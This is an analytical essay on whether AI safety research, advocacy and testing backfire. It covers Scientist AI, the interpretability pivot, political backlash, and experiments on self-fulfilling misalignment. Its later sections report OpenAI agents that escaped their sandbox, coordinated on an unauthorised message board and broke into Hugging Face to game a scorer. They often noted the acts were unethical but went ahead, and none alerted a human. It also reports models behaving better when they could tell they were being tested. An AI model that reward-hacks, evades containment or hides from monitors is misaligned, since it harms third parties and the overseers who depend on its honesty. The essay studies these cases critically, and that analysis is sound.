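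### Scientist AI and the worry that it will come too late

In April 2026, Yoshua Bengio described to Wiblin a rival approach that he calls Scientist AI, which his nonprofit LawZero is developing. Companies train today's models to imitate people and then to produce answers that people reward, and Bengio thinks both steps can give a model hidden goals. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, which doesn't require a new kind of neural network.

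Its training data would separate established facts, such as proofs and measurements, from claims people have made. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the system should conclude that they hold a false belief. Like a weather model, it would make predictions without preferring any outcome. A company could first use it to estimate whether another system's next action would cause harm. Later, developers could turn it into an agent by asking which action would probably achieve a user's goal safely.

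LawZero had raised about $35 million, less than 2% of what donors expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, and Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost billions. Critics worry that the leading companies will be too far ahead by the time such a model is ready. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, told Reed (2026) that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he said it could take 10 to 20.

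Bengio answers that relying entirely on patching current systems would be foolish when so much is at stake and so much is uncertain. That is a good reason to try something else, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on his version. His approach has a practical advantage over a completely new paradigm because it can reuse existing network designs and most of the same data. LawZero also plans to adapt existing open models. Doing so gives up the mathematical guarantees he hopes for, but it could quickly show whether a model can become more honest without becoming less capable.

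Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in the idea if, as Bengio believes, it might produce more capable models. Bengio said that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they have. Both explanations are plausible, but the best evidence for the idea would be a model trained this way that does well against an ordinary one of the same size.

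Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving and is supporting several neglected approaches. He thinks that safety researchers have badly neglected theory, and that AI can now do much of the work of proposing conjectures, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs. Resolution's theory differs from MIRI's, but if he is right, work that looked too slow in 2024 may be fast enough now, and a field that had kept no theorists would find it hard to benefit.

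### How quickly can a research team change direction?

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind is a good test of whether safety researchers can abandon an approach that disappoints them. The team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but in December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had dropped this as their main goal over the past year. They now choose concrete safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and measure whether the methods help.

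The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped each item would stand for one recognisable idea, such as a particular city. They measured progress by how accurately they could reconstruct the activity from a few items. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be before the method was useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

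The team learned more when it tried the method on practical tasks. It had expected detectors built with sparse autoencoders to work better than simpler ones on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The method also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. It was better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

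An example from Anthropic also influenced the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested ordinary use. When they subtracted that difference while the model was running, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, despite the work that had gone into them.

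The team announced a new direction about two years after it moved into sparse autoencoders. That is quick for a scientific field, and it might have been quicker if the practical tests had started sooner. But if Irving's forecast is right, another detour of that length would use up most of the remaining time. The researchers could at least apply their skills to the new problems. The change at MIRI was more disruptive. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) wrote that discussions of the decision, and later the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

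Some people think Nanda's team has made a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* defends the slower approach of seeking a real understanding of neural networks, in the hope that it will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. Darwin could probably not have listed the uses of the theory of evolution before he had thought of it. Practical tests can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues point out that a lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" may get an excellent score and still miss real deception.

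They accept that complete reverse-engineering might work with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop trying. The risk is that too many researchers will follow one influential team, and the field will then be as slow to leave the new approach as it was the old one.

### When safety researchers move into capabilities

Most people who train in AI safety seem to stay in it. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, looked up the careers of people who had finished before 2025. About 80% were still working on AI safety and about 10% were working on capabilities, few of them at leading AI companies. However, MATS has an interest in a good result, and the line between safety and capabilities work isn't always clear.

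A rough calculation indicates how much harm the departures might do. Suppose that of 100 graduates, 80 join a field of 600 technical safety researchers and ten join 10,000 capabilities researchers. The 80 enlarge the safety workforce by about 13%, while the ten enlarge the capabilities workforce by 0.1%. If a given percentage increase in the capabilities workforce does ten times as much harm as the same increase in the safety workforce does good, the harm is about 7.5% of the benefit. The harm would cancel the benefit only if the ten were about 13 times as productive as the average capabilities researcher. The calculation assumes that none of the graduates would have entered either field without the programme, but many of the ten probably had the skills to get a capabilities job anyway.

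Safety researchers can also be in the right field but at the wrong kind of organization. Irving thinks that many of those at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, which have fewer people with their knowledge. Their old employers would probably make up some of the lost work. He made this move himself, from AI companies to the UK government's AI Security Institute and then to Resolution, which is the opposite of the move critics fear.

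Averages are a poor guide to founders, who can create jobs for hundreds of other people. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all from the research group Epoch AI, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI developers can train and test agents, and its long-term aim is to automate all work. Epoch had received much of its funding from donors worried about AI, and some were dismayed that its staff had started a company to speed up AI development.

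But Epoch studied trends in AI rather than ways to make it safe, and its researchers did not all share their donors' worries. In 2024, a commenter on MIRI's newsletter described Barnett as an informed sceptic who was unusually persistent in arguing with the institute. Safety donors probably didn't turn him towards capabilities work, though they may have paid for some of the expertise and contacts that helped the founders start their company.

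## Does safety work provoke political opposition?

Policy work is the usual remedy for the harms that safety research might do. But people who campaign for rules on AI provoke opponents, who might leave the rules weaker than they were before the campaign.

Backlash here means only opposition that safety work causes or strengthens and that leaves a law or a company's own rules less protective than before. A defeated bill doesn't count, because the law stays the same, although the campaign has used up money and legislators' attention. Lobbying that companies would have paid for anyway doesn't count either, since most industries resist costly rules whoever proposes them.

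### The OpenAI board and the California bill

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the AI safety movement. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

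A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal blamed a loss of trust between Altman and the board, and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety probably had something to do with the distrust. But employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they would probably have fought any dismissal that threatened the sale. OpenAI lost two directors in the affair who were willing to overrule its chief executive, which is a real loss of protection, but safety work seems to have been a minor cause.

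Safety groups played a much larger part in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investment firms opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest models.

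Commercial interest explains much, but not all, of the opposition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that sceptics of catastrophic risk "coalesced in 2024", especially during the debate over this bill. Some were companies protecting themselves, and others were scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority because the case for the bill rested on beliefs about AI that they didn't share. Those scholars had little to gain financially and might never have organised without the bill.

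The campaign for SB 1047 lost that bill and gave its opponents a reason to organise, but it still made California's law stricter. After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, but California had no such law before.

### The charge of regulatory capture

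Anthropic supported SB 53. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry or company gets rules written for its own benefit. A large company can gain from an expensive rule if smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

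The charge that AI companies support safety rules to hold back start-ups doesn't fit SB 53 well. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had favoured exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A law with that exemption burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors but spares most start-ups. The charge would be more plausible against a licensing system, because newcomers might struggle to get a licence. An AI company can sincerely believe that a rule is necessary and also profit from it, so its motives don't settle whether the rule is good.

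Sacks's attack was clearly a response to safety work, and many Americans in the Verasight poll shared his suspicion of the companies' motives. An AI company's support may therefore make a good rule harder to pass. Safety advocates who work closely with Anthropic also risk losing credibility if the public sees their warnings as advertising.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had opposed SB 1047, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is also one of its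 biggest donors. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network's aims include punishing legislators who push state AI rules.

The AI industry might have spent this money even without a safety movement, judging by the cryptocurrency industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI donors have given more than $180 million to political groups on both sides of the argument, closely following a model that crypto companies had developed to fight regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto companies' spending on the 2026 midterms at about $170 million. They spent it even though nobody had warned that crypto might cause human extinction. An industry with that much at stake will also fight rules on privacy, copyright or discrimination. Safety advocates probably had more influence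 on which legislators Leading the Future attacked than on whether it existed.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and was running for Congress. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Based on figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the race took up more than two fifths of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

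Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has an obvious reason to see things that way, but Leading the Future's later behaviour supports him. In the general election it put most of its money into safe seats, and its largest expenditure on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed.

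By then some of the donors were having second thoughts. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still have frightened some legislators into silence, which election results can't show. The results are also poor evidence that voters rewarded safety, because most Republicans whom either network backed lost too.

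### Federal moves against state laws

The most serious threat from backlash is preemption, when a federal law or order overrides state laws. Preemption could remove the protections safety advocates won as well as those that existed before they began campaigning.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told Sacks to help draft a federal law to replace them.

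Safety work was only part of the reason. States had passed laws on fake sexual images, chatbots for children and automated hiring, and companies disliked following different rules in different states. Trump's order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, and that law has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the order told its drafters to leave state child-safety laws alone and did not protect laws on catastrophic risk, so Sacks's complaint may have had some effect.

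More recent proposals to override state laws offer safety advocates something in return. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and one safety group said it did too little. A Senate draft in September went further. It would also override state laws, but it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

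The 2025 freeze had offered no federal safeguards. The change began before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident can't fully explain it. Supporters of preemption probably have to concede more now because of years of safety campaigning and the state laws it produced.

How likely would preemption have to become before a campaign did more harm than good? Suppose existing state laws lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and a proposed law would lower it by another 0.2. Preemption would cancel both. Without the campaign, there is a 20% chance of preemption, so the expected protection is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 points. With the campaign, the new law has a probability *p* of passing and the chance of preemption becomes *q*. The campaign does good if

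(1 − *q*) × (0.1 + 0.2*p*) > 0.08.

| Chance that the new law passes (*p*) | The campaign does net harm if the chance of preemption rises from 20% to above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 80% | 69% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a noisy campaign for a bill that almost certainly won't pass is the riskiest kind, because it endangers existing protections for a small chance of new ones. A campaign with a good chance of success can provoke a lot of opposition and still be worthwhile. Even more opposition would be acceptable if preemption came with federal audits, as in the June draft.

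### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department was over how the department could use its Claude models, and had little to do with commercial lobbying. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

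In February 2026, the talks failed and the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the Department of Defense.

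Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August, a judge in California ruled that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and amounted to unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

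Katsas's reasoning should worry safety researchers more than the lost contract does. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a government that depends on those models may see that training as a means of sabotage. If other companies conclude that firm limits can lose them government business, they may offer weaker limits.

Still, the dispute is an imperfect example of backlash. Anthropic's two conditions concerned civil liberties and the laws of war as well as catastrophe. Dropping them would have given the department Claude without those limits, so the military's use of AI would have been no safer. By insisting on them, Anthropic lost influence over a customer that may now turn to less careful suppliers, which is a small example of the uneven-adoption argument. But it also showed that an AI company could refuse the government and survive, and it won one of its two lawsuits.

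### Evidence that warnings help

Warnings about AI have not made the public hostile to safety. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 50% in 2025. ChatGPT came out during the rise, so safety advocates can't take all the credit for it. They can take more credit for laws such as SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Legislators worried only about jobs or privacy would have had no reason to write that definition.

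*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. If the warnings did this, safety advocates would be weakening the case for other protections and alienating people who should be their allies.

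Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of the headlines about the threat to humanity, compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Scale | First test (February or May 2024) | Repeat (June 2024) |
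|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both results in the first row and the first result in the second row remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and disappeared when they repeated the test with a larger sample. In every condition, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. The headlines seem to have made some people more worried about AI in general.

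The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and a legislature may behave differently because it has time for only a few bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one explanation of how the talk might cause such a distraction, which is by creating hype and investment. A simpler account is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about existential risk.

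### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win control of Congress. These results are not necessarily a victory for the people who warn about AI.

But opponents of the data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A family can object to a higher electricity bill without having a view on whether AI will escape human control. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that people despise the building boom and AI systems whose makers say they "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". This is one campaigner's impression, and he mentioned catastrophe last, after the building boom and job losses.

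The votes suggest that the political danger for safety advocates has changed. In 2024 they had to worry that voters would see them as enemies of progress. Now they have many potential allies, but those allies want different things. A town that keeps out a data centre may lower its residents' bills without reducing catastrophic risk, because the developer can build in the next county. If safety advocates join the opposition to data centres, they may give the industry's supporters a reason to treat rules on dangerous models as another attempt to stop AI altogether.

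### Can safety policy concentrate power?

A safety policy might also do harm by working as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defending against superintelligence means "concentrating power and exercising central control over AI technology". They object most to nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download and modify.

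If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, many products will rely on the same models, and a single flaw will affect all of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when most machines ran the same software. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. A leak or a cheaper training method could also suddenly spread dangerous abilities in a society that had relied on the restrictions and neglected its other defences.

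*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restrictions tend to grow. Because rivals and downloadable models are only months behind the best systems, it argues, a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce will need ever stricter controls. The essay cites the designation of Anthropic as an early example of such control, although in that case the government punished a company for being too cautious. It also cites the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict encryption and even investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials later reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

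They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks and accidents. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. They also support transparency, audits and protection for whistleblowers, and regard export controls on chips as a modest step. SB 53 consists mostly of measures of this kind, so their argument is much stronger against licensing and bans than against the laws that safety advocates have won.

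The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It disputes the premise that AI will remain a fairly ordinary technology, but doesn't deny that central control has dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero, and they contrast it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project responds that forecasters also disagree about the risk of nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative until it was too late to prepare.

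If AI systems can become much more capable than people, resilience may fail against them, as a good password fails against a determined intelligence agency. Making such systems widely available would then be far more dangerous than leaving them with a few supervised companies. So the disagreement is mainly about how powerful AI will become, and each side can accept the other's reasoning about what would follow.

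A simpler answer is that power over AI is already concentrated. A handful of companies build the strongest models because few others can afford to, and they would do so even without safety laws. Outside audits and a duty to report accidents limit what those companies can do, so these rules reduce the concentration of power if they affect it at all. A power to block models is harder to judge. It could stop a reckless company, but the government that punished Anthropic for its limits could also use it.

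## Can warnings and tests cause the harm they are meant to prevent?

AI developers train new models on text they collect, including warnings about dangerous AI. A model trained on thousands of papers and stories in which AI systems deceive their developers may become more likely to deceive its own developers. Tests can do harm more directly, because a company has to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can.

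### How text about dangerous AI might shape a model

During pretraining, a language model learns how different people and characters behave, because this helps it predict the next word. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may act like the AI systems in its training text. These include HAL 9000, the computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the scheming systems that safety researchers describe in their papers.

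In 2025, the safety researcher Alex Turner warned that models could develop self-fulfilling misalignment, acting against their developers' intentions partly because their training text predicted that AI would. He wanted companies to measure the effect and, if it was strong, to change their training quickly.

Anthropic's safety research made one of its own models misbehave. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes played the part of a deceptive AI from the company's experiments, because transcripts of those experiments were in its training data. Anthropic corrected the problem with further training, so the research probably did no lasting harm.

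Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. The four main versions differed only in what their training text contained about AI:

- The baseline model got ordinary, unfiltered text.
- The filtered model got text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI, along with material about other sinister non-human minds.
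- A third model got the unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems misbehave.
- A fourth got the unfiltered text plus the same amount of invented material in which AI systems face similar choices and behave well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the action its developers wouldn't want. Each score is an average over eight versions of the prompt, half of which list the answers in reverse order.

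The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar writing on AI safety. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| Training text | Misalignment on article questions | Misalignment on textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
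| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples raised the score by only six points on the questions they dealt with and not at all on the others. A model that answered at random would score 50%, and even the model with the worst training text scored close to that.

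Removing discussion of AI lowered the score on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including fiction, news and harmless remarks about AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing safety advocates' warnings.

Companies train models further before releasing them, and similar training weakened the effects. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The baseline model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the baseline, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to recognise. Bad examples could still do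 lasting damage if the researchers added them near the end of pretraining.

These were small models answering simple questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up with a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

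On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three scored much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The gaps mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversation, both copies with extra documents behaved at least as well as the copy without them, and on one test the copy with bad examples did best. On agent tasks, such as impossible programming problems that gave the models an incentive to cheat, the copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

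OpenAI has no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes helped. It also warns that the extra documents may have taught the models to recognise tests rather than behave better. It used only 340 million tokens of these documents, compared with about 5.5 billion in the original experiment. The effect is real in small models, but neither experiment shows that warnings about AI make a modern agent more dangerous.

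### Should people write less about AI risk?

Critics can easily turn Turner's warning against people who worry about AI by saying that the only real danger comes from those people's speculation. One reader asked Turner to make clear that nobody should expect AI to be safe just because people believe it will be, and that people must remain free to discuss how it could go wrong. The reader argued for intervening in how AI is trained, not in what people discuss.

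Turner agreed and added a note saying so. He also doubted that self-censorship would make much difference to a training set of trillions of tokens. He still thought that public discussion would do some harm if the effect proved strong and companies did nothing about it.

Another reader argued that the warnings were a mistake only if ordinary training text is safe without them and dangerous with them. If the text is safe even with the warnings in it, they did no harm. If it would be dangerous even without them, people need the warnings to find out. Even without the warnings, the training data would contain stories about murderous computers, which novelists and film-makers were producing long before most safety researchers began to write.

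This argument ignores quantity, because a lot of text about dangerous AI could still be worse than a little. But the experiment is reassuring on this point, because 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, equivalent to about 40,000 books of 100,000 words each, raised the score by only six points on one set of questions. Safety writers could not plausibly keep that much text out of a large model's training data by holding back.

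The good examples also wouldn't exist if people had avoided the subject. Many describe an AI system that considers a harmful act, such as deceiving its overseers, and decides against it. Including these documents worked far better than removing discussion of AI altogether. An AI system also needs to know what deception looks like if developers want to use it to detect deception in other AI systems.

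Developers have more reason to keep detailed accounts of how they monitor their models out of training data. These accounts might help a model work out when someone is checking its reasoning, even if they don't affect its inclinations. Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out particularly harmful material of this kind. Developers can do that without asking anyone to stop publishing, although copies and summaries will get past the filter.

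The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has made the problem more urgent. The published reports quote OpenAI's agents reasoning about how to cheat and how to tamper with their own records, and future models may train on those quotations. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it is adding more examples of safe behaviour to pretraining and doing more to remove AI-generated text that could teach bad behaviour.

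### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack to decide what protections they need. In July, it gave a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to several models, including a powerful research model that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and without access to the internet. They got around both restrictions, and over about two and a half days they broke into Hugging Face's computers. They also gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its agents with it four days later.

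Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

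Many of the agents had been working on exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat their way to a pass. They already had a way to produce the right answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the exercises had no such check.

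Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found a few that considered alerting a human, but none of these did so. They may have missed exceptions, because they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had no mandate to examine how the behaviour had arisen during training.

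Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This was modest damage for an attack by 700 agents, but they had obtained credentials that could have let them do much more.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

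Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That may be true, but it is a weak defence if the other labs contain their tests better.

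### Was this a cost of testing or of development?

Critics of safety work could fairly point out that OpenAI was running a safety test when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Without the test, these agents would not have attacked it that week. OpenAI had removed safeguards to get an accurate result and set some exercises that may have no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

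But the behaviour began before the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May and June, when the company was training several research models. In one training task, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, so it tried to get onto the internet to fetch them. Other agents left one another notes asking for missing files, and these notes grew into the first message board. During one training run, agents probed the systems around their tasks more and more often, and the training rewarded them for it.

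If OpenAI had never tested the research model's hacking, the model would probably have had the same habits and skills. It might have attacked someone during ordinary training, or after OpenAI's staff began using it for their work. So the only harm to count against testing is the harm it added by making an attack more likely or worse.

Much of that added harm came from how OpenAI ran the test. Measuring a model's hacking ability requires removing the filters that block hacking tasks, but the monitors that alert staff when an agent strays from its task can stay on. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and of most agents that wrote code for its staff, but it did not monitor these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

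OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious activity to agents doing the same hacking exercises and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI has an interest in presenting the attack as an accident during responsible testing, and Bonta in presenting it as the result of putting growth before safety. The events of May and June favour Bonta's account, because they show the problem wasn't confined to safety tests. Most of the damage seems to have come from development and poor containment, and only a small part from testing itself.

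Hugging Face had to deal with the damage whatever its cause. Bonta argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The cost to others is easy to overlook because a company's safety budget includes the staff and computing power for a test but not repairs at another company.

The test also had a benefit. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. But a test with better containment and monitoring could have revealed the same behaviour without an attack on another company.

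### The anthrax letters

A precedent from biodefence, the effort to protect people from biological weapons, had far worse consequences. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland.

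Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the spores and the skill to use them came from research meant to protect people from anthrax. The motive may have come from that research too, since investigators believed Ivins wanted to revive interest in a struggling vaccine programme.

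Biodefence would then deserve more of the blame for the letters than safety testing does for the attack on Hugging Face. AI companies would build models that can hack even without safety testing, because the same skills make the models better programmers. But without a biodefence programme, hardly anyone in the United States would have kept large amounts of purified, deadly anthrax.

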